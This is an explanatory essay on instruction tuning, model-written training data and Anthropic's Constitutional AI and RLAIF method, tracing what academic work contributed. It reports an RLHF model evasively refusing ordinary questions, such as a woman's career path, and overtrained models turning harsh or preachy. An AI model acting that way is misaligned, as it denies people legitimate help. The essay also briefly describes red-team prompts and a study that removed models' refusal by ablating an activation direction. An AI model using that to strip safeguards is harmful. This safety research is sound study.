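# Instruction tuning, model-generated training data and the origins of AI feedback methods

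## The question and the concepts it needs

AI feedback is a family of methods for training language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model, rather than a person, writes the critiques, corrections or comparisons that a model learns from. The best-known example is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, in which a model criticised and rewrote answers, and picked the better of two, using a short list of written principles.

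In one account, academic machine learning deserves much of the credit for making AI feedback possible. Academic researchers had already taught models to follow written instructions (FLAN and T0 are the usual examples) and to write their own training data (Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions), and AI companies then built on both. Did academic machine learning supply something that AI feedback needed in order to work? The question is partly about history and partly about what language models can do, and both parts require some vocabulary.

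### Continuing a text and obeying it

Building a language model starts with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) at every position. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to give the token that came next a higher probability. In an example from *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside the field, a model continuing "The study found that" might give "participants" a probability of 8%, "women" 6% and "men" 5%, with lower probabilities for thousands of other tokens. To produce text, the model draws one token from such a list, adds it to the text and predicts again.

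A base model has only been pretrained, and it completes text. Given "The capital of the United States is", it will very likely supply the right city, because that is how such sentences continue. But it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with another question, "What is the capital of Germany?" The second example comes from *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert.

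OpenAI published a similar case in January 2022, using GPT-3, its 2020 base model with 175 billion parameters. The prompt, reproduced in lecture slides from Linköping University, asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, answered with a sentence about people who went to the moon and sent back pictures. Jan Leike, who headed OpenAI's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), explained GPT-3's behaviour to Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying, "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." This is a single chosen case, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 failed in this way. Kahn (2022), who also got the example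 from Leike, wrote only that GPT-3 "might well" respond this way, in *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"*.

The continuation is a reasonable prediction, since a page with one request like that probably contains more. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, attributes the problem to the training objective, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. But a base model can have an ability and still not use it on request, so GPT-3 may have been able to explain the moon landing. OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says the further training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the ground that it took less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

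Few-shot prompting draws out such abilities without changing the model. The user puts worked examples before the real case. For translation, the user might write several English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then an English sentence with nothing after it, so that the most likely continuation is a translation. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the model's input. They also tested GPT-3 with one example, and with only a written instruction, which they called zero-shot. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The examples helped, but GPT-3 answered most of the questions without them, so a base model can respond usefully to some bare requests. Trivia questions may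 be an easier case, though, because the form of the answer is obvious, unlike that of an explanation for a child.

### Training a base model to obey

The more thorough remedy is further training. Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model on a much smaller set of pairs of inputs and good outputs, such as "Explain photosynthesis in simple terms" and a clear explanation. The objective is still to predict the next token, but usually only the output tokens count, so the model learns to write answers rather than more questions. When the inputs are written instructions, the procedure is called instruction tuning, whether people or models wrote the pairs. FLAN and T0 used task-collection tuning, in which the pairs come from existing language-processing datasets rewritten as instructions. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the answers.

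Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds comparisons between answers. Suppose a model produces two explanations of the moon landing and a person marks the clearer one. A second model, the preference model, learns from many thousands of such choices to give any answer a score that predicts what people would choose. The language model then produces answers, and training shifts it towards the kind that score well. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors for this. The fine-tuning stage used about 13,000 prompts, the preference model 33,000, and the reinforcement learning 31,000 with no human labels. The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. So prompting produced some of the improvement that training did, but a good deal less, at least on requests from OpenAI's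 customers.

AI feedback uses a model in place of the contractor. In one step of Constitutional AI, a model receives a conversation with two possible answers, A and B, and the question "Which of these assistant responses is less harmful?" The probabilities it assigns to the two letters become the training label. RLHF in which a model makes some or all of the comparisons is called RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback. In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues kept human comparisons for helpfulness and replaced only those for harmlessness.

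AI feedback is attractive partly because it saves labor and money. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, while Bai and colleagues set out to train for harmlessness with about ten principles. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that in 2026 a comparison costs about a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from a model.

### The account in five premises

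Two published statements come close to the account that credits academic research. The RLHF Book has it that most later training, from the collection of preference data onwards, "cannot be performed" without basic instruction following, and it names FLAN and T0 among the works behind the rise of instruction tuning. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey, explains AI feedback by the "high steerability" of language models: developers can prompt a model towards stated objectives and then train on what comes out. Neither goes so far as to trace Anthropic's method to academic work. For that, the argument needs five premises:

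1. AI feedback needs a model that can act on a written principle that its training did not cover.
2. Pretraining alone does not give a model that ability to a usable degree.
3. The training that gave it to the models in question came from academic instruction tuning.
4. AI feedback needs models whose output is good enough to train on.
5. Academic work established that their output is good enough.

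The first three make an argument about following instructions and the last two make one about data, and either argument could be right even if the other is wrong. They also need different kinds of evidence. Experiments can test what AI feedback needs from a model and what pretraining provides, but only dates, citations and training recipes can show where a company's models got an ability or where its researchers got an idea.

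Constitutional AI requires, almost by definition, a model that can act on an unfamiliar principle, because its purpose is to let people change a model's behaviour by rewriting a sentence. This requirement is less obvious for AI feedback in general. Bai and colleagues note that in ordinary RLHF the reward already comes from a model, the preference model, and that model works without any written principle. The tasks also seem to differ in difficulty. Rewriting an answer to remove harm looks harder than choosing between two answers, and Bai and colleagues used an RLHF-trained model for the rewriting but typically a pretrained model, with a few worked examples in its prompt, for the choosing. Practice has since changed, and *Position* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate base models, describes the judges in RLAIF as models that have already had preference training.

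The claim about pretraining depends on what "usable" means. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) supports it in passing, remarking that base models do not reliably follow instructions on their own. But the remedy there was to put three worked examples in the prompt, which involves no training. Someone who thinks few-shot prompting is an acceptable way to run a feedback model will read that as evidence against the claim.

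Recent base models are also a poor guide to what pretraining alone could do in 2022, even when they follow instructions well. *Position* defines a base model as one that has only been pretrained, but it counts mid-training, a late phase that uses smaller and usually more specialised data, as part of pretraining. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that more and more mainstream models are given instruction data in that phase. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) adds that it cannot be ruled out that base models such as Llama and Mistral learned from other models' outputs.

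An obvious alternative to the premise about where the training came from is that the company paid people to teach its models to follow instructions, as OpenAI did. The model that rewrote responses in Constitutional AI had also learned from human comparisons. This doesn't fully settle the question, because a company might collect its own data and still get the idea from someone else's paper.

How reliable a model must be to generate or supervise training data may depend on the task. Lambert judges that models became reliable enough with the class of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and that earlier ones such as GPT-3.5-Turbo were not. Constitutional AI is older than GPT-4 but already used model-generated training data. Bai and colleagues found that their model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but that its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers.

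Finally, Self-Instruct and Unnatural Instructions showed that models can write useful training data, but the fifth premise also requires that academic work showed this before the people who built the first AI feedback systems relied on it.

### What "enabler" can mean

The claim that academic work enabled AI feedback may mean that the work was necessary, so AI feedback could not have worked without it. A single working system that did not rely on the work would refute this. The claim may also have the weaker meaning that the work helped by making AI feedback cheaper, better or earlier, which is a matter of degree and much easier to show. Or it may mean that the work was the historical source from which the builders took the ability or the idea.

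A technique can be necessary for a piece of work even if the people doing that work did not learn it from its best-known source. Gutenberg is the best-known printer to have used movable metal type, but Korean printers used it for a Buddhist anthology in 1377, 78 years before he finished his Bible, so they cannot have learned it from him. Similarly, instruction following could be indispensable to AI feedback, and FLAN could be the most famous way of producing it, but Anthropic's models might have acquired it by another route. Conversely, a laboratory can take an idea from a paper it could have managed without.

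### Who counts as academic

OpenAI describes FLAN and T0 as research with "academic NLP datasets" (NLP is natural language processing). Here "academic" describes the datasets and does not indicate who employed the researchers. People use the word more broadly in conversation. In a comment on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader accepts a prediction about academia only if "academia" is changed to "academia + industry".

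This research involves three kinds of group. University groups are academic in the ordinary sense. Industrial research groups, such as Google's, belong to companies but publish on machine learning in general, much as universities do, and people sometimes loosely call them academic too. Company alignment teams work on making their employer's own models behave as people intend. InstructGPT came from one of these teams. Ouyang and colleagues call it a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team.

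Anthropic fits the scheme less well. Lambert's Interconnects newsletter piece *Beyond human data* describes the company as both a safety research organisation and a startup. Lambert thinks this is why RLAIF first appeared inside an application, when a general paper on the technique would normally have come first.

People also move between these groups. Jared Kaplan's affiliations on the GPT-3 paper were Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI, and Kaplan is the last author of *Constitutional AI*. Tom Brown, Ben Mann, Amanda Askell, Sam McCandlish and Dario Amodei are also named on both papers. When they moved to Anthropic, they could bring whatever they had learned by 2020 about steering a base model with examples.

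## What Constitutional AI asks of its models, step by step

Constitutional AI steers some models mainly with worked examples and others mainly with written instructions. Bai and colleagues released the method on 15 December 2022. They wanted to take an assistant that would help with almost anything, including crimes, and make it harmless without having people label any answers as harmful. They had base models of up to 52 billion parameters and a helpful-only model, trained from a base model by RLHF on comparisons of helpfulness alone.

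The method has two stages. In the first, the helpful-only model answers red-team prompts, which are messages meant to provoke harmful answers. It then criticises and rewrites its answers, and the researchers fine-tune a base model on the rewritten versions. The second stage uses reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train for harmlessness. The table lists the separate jobs in each stage.

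| Job | Model | What steers it | Ability the job needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing extra red-team prompts | Base model | Examples of such prompts | Continuing a pattern |
| Answering red-team prompts | Helpful-only model | The prompt itself | Doing what a user asks, harmful or not |
| Criticising an answer | Helpful-only model | A written request and worked examples | Applying a written principle to a text and explaining the fault |
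| Revising an answer | Helpful-only model | A written request and worked examples | Rewriting a text to meet a written demand |
| Producing two answers to compare | Model from the first stage | The prompt itself | Giving varied answers, most of them acceptable |
| Comparing two answers | Usually a base model | A written principle and worked examples | Giving the letter of the better answer a higher probability |
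| Comparing with chain of thought | Helpful-only model | A principle, worked examples and a request to think step by step | Reasoning in writing about a principle, then choosing |

The paper is inconsistent about which model the first stage trains. In the abstract, the researchers fine-tune "the original model" on the revisions, which sounds like the helpful-only model, but in the methods section they fine-tune a base model. Starting from a base model, the new model had to learn to follow instructions from text the helpful-only model wrote. To keep it helpful, Bai and colleagues added the helpful-only model's answers to 135,296 ordinary requests for help written by people, with two answers per request. The first stage of Constitutional AI therefore includes instruction tuning on model-generated data, although the helpful-only model's own ability to follow instructions came from human comparisons.

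### Rewriting an answer

In the paper's main example, a person asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The helpful-only model agrees and recommends an app with the made-up name VeryEasyHack. The researchers then add a fixed request for the model to identify ways its last response was harmful, unethical or illegal, among other faults. The model writes that breaking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. The researchers add a second fixed request for a rewrite without any such content, and the model advises against the idea and mentions the legal risk.

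The researchers then delete everything between the question and the rewrite, which leaves a request for help with hacking followed by a refusal that gives reasons. A model trained on enough of these pairs learns to respond that way without writing a critique first. The shortened conversation has the same form as the original, so the researchers can run the procedure on it again.

Each principle pairs a critique request with a matching revision request. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each round. Many are close to paraphrases of each other and concern harm in general. Some concern narrower questions, such as whether the answer is suitable for young children, whether it is misogynistic, or whether a sensitive friend or therapist might have said it.

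Crowdworkers had written 42,496 red-team prompts for earlier research. A base model, given a few of these as examples, generated another 140,335, so more than three quarters of the 182,831 prompts came from a model. The helpful-only model went through four rounds of critique and revision for each prompt, producing about 731,000 revisions. Fine-tuning used revisions from every round.

This stage is necessary because reinforcement learning makes a model produce more of the answers that score well, but the model has to produce some of them first. If it nearly always explains how to get into the wifi, there are very few good answers to reward. Training on the revisions first moves the model's typical answers closer to the desired ones. Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model more helpful and more harmless than a base model, and more harmless than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than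 a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF with human labels for harm.

### Mistakes in critiques and revisions

The helpful-only model had been trained with RLHF, but it sometimes wrote a critique when asked for a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues fixed this with few-shot prompting, putting five worked examples of critique and revision before the real case. In two of the five, the original answer is already acceptable, so the critique approves it and the revision repeats it word for word, which shows that a revision need not change anything. One of the other critiques contains an error, calling arson dangerous and illegal but then saying it "should be condoned".

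The paper's appendix shows how inaccurate the critiques could be. It follows one prompt, about stealing from a grocery store, through all four rounds. The first critique is that the answer gives practical advice on committing a crime, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The second critique describes this revision as perfect. The third is that the answer should have pointed out that theft is illegal, which it already had. The fourth is that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although nobody in the conversation had mentioned a child, presumably because the randomly chosen principle was about children. Even so, every revision was far less harmful than the original answer, and nearly all of the improvement came from the first one.

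The researchers measured this across many prompts by scoring the answers with a preference model trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers warn that these scores are less reliable at high values, so the later gains may be smaller than they look.

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision directly, without a critique. In small models, revisions scored clearly better for harmlessness when they followed a critique, but in large models the difference almost disappeared. This fits the grocery example, where the revisions improved on the original even though some critiques were mistaken. The revision request already lists the kinds of content to remove, so a capable model can act on it without a critique. They kept the critiques because they may make the model's reasoning more transparent. This reason is slightly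 odd, since an inaccurate critique is a poor guide to why the model changed its answer.

Later experiments on small models suggest that open-ended criticism is itself a hard task. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) tested critique and revision in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse by removing one direction from their internal activations, then gave them 90 harmful prompts. The two models built on Llama, Meta's open model family, improved the most. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to identify their answers as harmful, and some critiques proposed ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 tended to identify the problem but then add a warning and leave the harmful content in place.

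In the same study, the altered Qwen2.5 often missed harm when it had to write the criticism itself, but it could still classify harmful situations correctly in a multiple-choice format. When asked whether a described act was wrong, it almost always replied "no", and its accuracy on that test fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. The alteration may have caused some of this, since it also worsened the model's performance in mathematics and general knowledge.

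Bad revisions can also damage the model that trains on them. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%, but scores on a general conversation test dropped by 9.8%. The final model also began to end its answers with the same friendly sign-off over and over. Zhang traced this to revisions that contained strings of repeated emojis, and concluded that small models may write too poorly to improve themselves. The experiment can't really establish that, because it included no larger model for comparison, and Zhang's own remedy is to clean the revisions before training.

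### Turning a choice into a label

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model produces two answers to each red-team prompt. A feedback model then receives the conversation, one principle from a separate list of 16, the two answers labeled (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". Several solved comparisons precede this material, each with its own randomly drawn principle. Bai and colleagues use the log-probabilities of the two options rather than a written answer. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to (A) and (B) as the next piece of text.

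Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-probabilities are −1.2 for (A) and −2.0 for (B). As ordinary probabilities these are about 0.30 and 0.14. They don't add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to other continuations. Dividing each by their sum takes care of that:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{-1.2}}{e^{-1.2} + e^{-2.0}} \approx 0.69, \qquad p_B \approx 0.31$$

The pair (0.69, 0.31) is a soft label. A hard label would record only that A won, as (1, 0).

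The labels then train the preference model, which reads one answer at a time and gives it a score *r*. For a hard label, Anthropic's earlier paper *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) gives the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, as

$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{bad}} - r_{\text{good}}}\right)$$

The loss is close to zero when the good answer scores far above the bad one, and it grows when the order is wrong. For a soft label the natural extension is cross-entropy, which Google researchers also used in their later version of the method, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) report in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. It comes to a weighted average of the losses for the two possible verdicts:

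$$L = p_A \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_B - r_A}\right) + p_B \log\left(1 + e^{\,r_A - r_B}\right)$$

With the label (0.69, 0.31), the loss is lowest, at about 0.62, when A scores 0.8 above B, which is the gap between −1.2 and −2.0. If the preference model scores A 3 above B, the loss rises to 0.98, so training narrows the gap. With the hard label (1, 0), a gap of 3 would give a loss of only 0.05, and a larger gap would lower it further. Soft labels therefore train the preference model on how much better one answer is, as well as which is better.

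Soft labels only help if the feedback model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that, for example, the options it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues found the model reasonably well calibrated on their test questions. They got much better results with soft labels than with hard ones, and they suspect that calibration is the reason.

Calibration may also be a reason to prefer a base model for this job. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), another Anthropic study, includes a quick test of a model after RLHF, whose probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. Reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Dividing the log-probabilities by 2.5 before normalising them largely fixed the problem on several tests, so RLHF had not destroyed the information, but a base model could supply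 usable soft labels without this correction.

The order of the answers can also distort a label. Lee and colleagues found that models, especially small ones, tend to favour an answer because of its position. They had their feedback model judge every pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results.

Bai and colleagues made 182,831 harmlessness comparisons in this way, one for each red-team prompt from the first stage, and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People still supplied more than 40% of the comparisons. For the reinforcement learning, which needs no labels, they used all the earlier prompts plus 491,142 new red-team prompts and 474,300 new requests for help, all of the new ones written by models. Models wrote about 86% of the roughly 1.28 million prompts used in this stage.

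### Reasoning before choosing

Bai and colleagues also tried having the feedback model reason in writing before it chose. They used the helpful-only model because it usually wrote better reasoning than a base model, and they rephrased the task as a conversation to suit it. The prompt began with hand-written examples and ended with "Let's think step by step". In one example, a person asks about the weakest points of the human body, and the reasoning leads to the answer with less detail about how to attack them.

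The model's reasoning usually ended by naming the better option, in a sentence like "Therefore, option (B) is the best response". The model then gave that option's letter a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0, because it was repeating its own conclusion. These probabilities were a poor measure of how close the comparison had been. The model might have reached the opposite verdict if it had reasoned through the same pair again. Averaging over several attempts would have revealed this, but it would have required running the model several times for each label.

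The researchers chose a simpler solution and clamped the probabilities, which means moving any value outside a fixed range to the nearest limit. With a range of 40% to 60%, a label of 99% for A becomes 60%. A 99% label trains the preference model towards a score gap of about 4.6 between the answers, while a 60% label trains it towards a gap of only about 0.4. Since the raw values were nearly all extreme, most clamped labels must have been either 60% or 40%, so they still showed which answer was preferred but very little about how strongly.

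Clamping the scores to between 20% and 80% helped slightly, and clamping them to between 40% and 60% helped more. Without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses. Perhaps the wide score gaps rewarded the model for exaggerating whatever set the winning answers apart, such as a disapproving tone.

Models that trained for too long still exaggerated. They became harsh with people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of their answers. Bai and colleagues then rewrote some of the principles to discourage preachy or accusatory responses. The behaviour seemed to improve, though they report this as an impression and give no measurement. It is still the paper's most direct evidence that rewording a principle could change a model's behaviour.

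### The results against RLHF

For the main test, crowdworkers talked with two models at once and picked the better answer to each message. The researchers converted 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

The crowdworkers judged the Constitutional AI models significantly more harmless than two other models. One was the helpful-only model. The other was trained to be both helpful and harmless from human comparisons, using the procedure in Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The Constitutional AI version with chain of thought was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the version without it.

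The paper presents the scores in charts, and a DeepLearning.AI article, *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, puts helpfulness at around 110 for Constitutional AI, 100 for the model with human labels for both qualities and 145 for the helpful-only model. These gaps are small, since a model with a 35-point lead would win about 55% of the time and one with a 10-point lead would win close to 50% of the time.

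The harmlessness result needs more caution because the instructions to the crowdworkers had changed. When Anthropic collected its human harm labels, workers often rewarded evasive answers, and the RLHF model learned to give them. Asked about the best career path for a woman, it replied only that it was unable to respond. For the new test, the researchers told workers to prefer an answer that engages with the question over an evasive one if both are equally harmless. The RLHF model was therefore judged by a standard that conflicted with its training data, while Constitutional AI was designed partly to avoid evasiveness. Reinforcement learning also started from a base model for RLHF but from the model produced by the first stage for Constitutional AI.

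A second measure does not depend on the new instructions. The researchers trained a model to predict the harmfulness score, from 0 to 4, that crowdworkers would give a conversation, and used it to score answers to 64 red-team prompts. The helpful-only model became more harmful during training, while the RLHF model trained with human harm labels and both Constitutional AI models became less harmful. Human harm labels therefore also worked, and the advantage of Constitutional AI in the main test probably comes partly from its models being less evasive.

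Lee and colleagues point out that none of this isolates the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels. They ran that comparison using Anthropic's published conversations and kept the rest of the training the same. Human raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels and 76% after training on human ones. But the model that produced the AI labels was instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't show that a base model would have done as well.

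### How much instruction following the method needed

Premise 1 is that AI feedback needs a model that can act on a written principle its training did not cover. This looks right for critique and revision. Bai and colleagues start from the helpful-only model, describe the general requirement as "any model trained to follow instructions", and say that the method "bootstraps" this ability. Zhang likewise put Llama 3-8B through instruction tuning first and called the resulting ability to hold a conversation essential. But these are design choices, and neither study reports what happens if a base model does the revising. Bai and colleagues even expected that a base model with extensive prompting could become helpful and learn to follow instructions without any human feedback, but they left that for future work.

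For the plain comparisons, however, a base model given a few examples produced labels good enough to train a model that crowdworkers preferred on harmlessness. In this case at least, the feedback model did not need any instruction training.

It is harder to tell whether the base model was acting on the principles. Nearly all of the 16 ask for the less harmful or more ethical answer, so a model that had learned from the examples to prefer the nicer answer could have ignored the principle and still produced much the same labels. Using many principles did make the preference model more robust, and the rewritten ones apparently had some effect, so the wording probably mattered. But the task was a mild test of whether the model could follow an unfamiliar instruction. A principle that went against the model's usual preferences, such as one asking for the blunter answer, would have tested this better.

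The choice of a base model has also not lasted. Lambert notes that reading off the probabilities of A and B has mostly been replaced by judges that explain their reasoning before they choose. In 2022, Bai and colleagues switched to the helpful-only model for comparisons that included this kind of reasoning.

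## Instruction tuning on collections of language tasks

The helpful-only model in Constitutional AI learned to follow instructions by training on people's comparisons of its answers. Between April 2021 and October 2022, researchers at universities, non-profit institutes and companies developed another method, task-collection tuning, which trains one model on a mixture of labelled datasets rewritten as instructions. Researchers in natural language processing had already built hundreds of these datasets, such as film reviews marked positive or negative and sentences paired with their translations.

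The claim that academic work enabled AI feedback rests on the assumption that instruction tuning gave models a general ability to follow instructions. The experiments mostly support that assumption, but later studies raised doubts about how much of the improvement came from reading the instructions.

### Turning a dataset into instructions

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. In an example from *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023), the first text is a passage explaining that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the second is the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". An NLI dataset stores the two texts with a label, which here means that the second does not follow from the first.

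To turn this into an instruction, a researcher writes a template with gaps for the two texts. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021), which introduced T0, gives one of the form "If … is true, is it also true that …?" Once the gaps are filled, the model is asked whether, if a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, it is also true that a female rabbit is called a buck. The correct output is "no". Another template could begin with a command, such as "Read the passage and decide whether the statement follows from it", and then give the passage, the statement and the permitted answers. The correct output would still be "no". Since a template works for every item in its dataset, writing one sentence can produce thousands of training examples.

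Testing a model on a new dataset may not show whether it can follow instructions. If a model trains on one NLI dataset and is tested on another, the sentences are new, but the model has already learned to decide whether one text follows from another. It could recognise the familiar layout and answer correctly without using the instruction.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) introduced FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They grouped their datasets into clusters by kind of task and removed a whole cluster from training before testing on it. When they tested on natural language inference (NLI), they also removed the paraphrase cluster, because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is a very similar task. They had to train a separate model for each cluster they tested.

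### Natural Instructions

The first of these collections used instructions that people had written for other people. In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues from the Allen Institute for AI, the University of Washington and Arizona State University obtained the guidelines that the creators of nine datasets had given to crowdworkers. They split the guidelines into 61 small tasks, such as writing a question about a given fact or writing a wrong answer to a question. Each task had a definition, and most also had a list of things to avoid and examples of good and bad answers.

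They trained BART, a model with only 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. They scored its answers with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much of an answer's wording matches a reference answer in the same order. BART scored 32 with full instructions and 13 when it was trained and tested without them. Training on more tasks helped only the version that had instructions. When the researchers trained BART separately on each test task, it averaged 66, so instructions were still much less effective than training on the task itself.

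Mishra and colleagues also reported that BART beat GPT-3 by 32 to 24, despite being more than a thousand times smaller. BART's lead depended on the prompt. When they removed the examples of bad answers, BART rose to 35 and GPT-3 to 44. They ran GPT-3 through OpenAI's "davinci-instruct" engine, so this version may already have had some instruction training.

### FLAN

Google Research released FLAN in September 2021. Wei and colleagues started from LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter base model, and grouped 62 public datasets into twelve clusters. They wrote ten templates for each dataset. Up to three reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review expressing a given opinion instead of identifying the opinion in a review. The tuning took about 60 hours and used fewer than 2% as many training steps as pretraining.

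FLAN is best known for beating GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in its prompt. FLAN without examples also beat GPT-3 with a few examples on 10 of the datasets. In both comparisons, the researchers used the prompt template that did best on a separate set of examples, so a user's first prompt would probably do somewhat worse.

GPT-3 and FLAN also differ in their pretraining, so LaMDA-PT is a better comparison for judging the effect of the tuning. FLAN did better than LaMDA-PT on most datasets, but on only three of seven tasks that tested common sense or the meaning of pronouns. Those seven tasks took the form of unfinished sentences, which a base model is already trained to complete, so an instruction adds little.

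In this comparison, Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT the prompts from the GPT-3 paper instead of FLAN's instructions, because they considered it unsuitable for natural instructions without tuning. Their results show that tuning with instructions improved on ordinary prompting, but not how badly the base model would have handled the instructions, which is what the second premise of the account is about.

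The researchers then changed one part of the method at a time. They held out NLI, common-sense reasoning and factual questions, and trained on one to seven of the other clusters. Average performance on the held-out tasks rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven.

Instruction tuning clearly improved the performance of models with 68 and 137 billion parameters on held-out tasks, but reduced that of models with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning about 40 training tasks may use up a small model's whole capacity, leaving none for learning to follow instructions in general.

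The researchers also tested whether the model needed instructions during training or simply benefited from training on many tasks. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and its translation "Le chien court.", and another with only the task and dataset name before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on held-out tasks. The test was slightly unfair to the first version, which had seen no instructions in training but was given them in testing. But the second version also did badly when it was tested with dataset names, as in its training.

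### T0

T0 followed in October 2021 from BigScience, an open collaboration with members from the AI company Hugging Face, Brown University and many other companies and universities. Sanh and colleagues invited the research community to write prompts and encouraged variety. One prompt for recognising paraphrases is worded as if from an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two questions. At the time of the paper, the collection, called P3, had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets.

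Sanh and colleagues trained T0 from the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google model in which one part reads the input and another writes the output. They held four kinds of task out of a single model's training: NLI, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and choosing between the meanings of a word. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from these tasks, at about a sixteenth of the size. They used the median score over all of their prompts, a stricter standard than choosing the best one.

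They also varied the number of prompts. A single prompt per dataset was enough to improve substantially on the untuned T5. Moving from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median on 8 of the 11 datasets, and on 7 of them it made the model less sensitive to wording. Adding prompts that altered the original task, such as writing a question for a given answer, improved results further on 9 datasets. Using prompts from more datasets also raised scores but did not reliably reduce sensitivity to wording.

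Sanh and colleagues tested how GPT-3 handled different wordings by giving it the ten prompts they had used to test T0 on RTE, an NLI dataset with two possible answers. GPT-3 scored 58.8% with the prompt that matched the one in its own paper. Its median score on the other nine was about 53%, close to chance. Sanh and colleagues concluded only that T0 could be more robust to wording than GPT-3. The low scores also support the premise that pretraining alone did not make models usable, at least with bare instructions. The feedback model in Constitutional AI was given worked examples as well as instructions.

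T0 and FLAN gave opposite results for small models. Tuning worsened the performance of the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA-PT in Google's FLAN experiment but improved that of a 3-billion-parameter T5 in BigScience's T0 experiment. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5's different design and pretraining, or their more varied prompts, might explain this. The design can't be the whole explanation, because tuning also improved the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which continues text as LaMDA-PT does. Its accuracy on unfamiliar classification tasks rose from 4% to 59% in Kung and Peng's *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023).

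### Larger collections

The group behind Natural Instructions expanded its collection from 61 tasks to 1,616, with help from 88 contributors, some of them students doing a class project. The result, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), covers 76 types of task and 55 languages. Its task definitions average 57 words, compared with about 8 for FLAN's instructions. The researchers trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on this collection and called the resulting model Tk-Instruct.

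Tk-Instruct scored 62.0 on ROUGE-L across 119 English tasks from held-out categories, compared with 52.1 for InstructGPT and 45.0 for GPT-3. Each prompt included a task definition and two worked examples. The ranking depends on the requests, since Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did better than models trained on FLAN and T0 data on prompts from OpenAI's customers.

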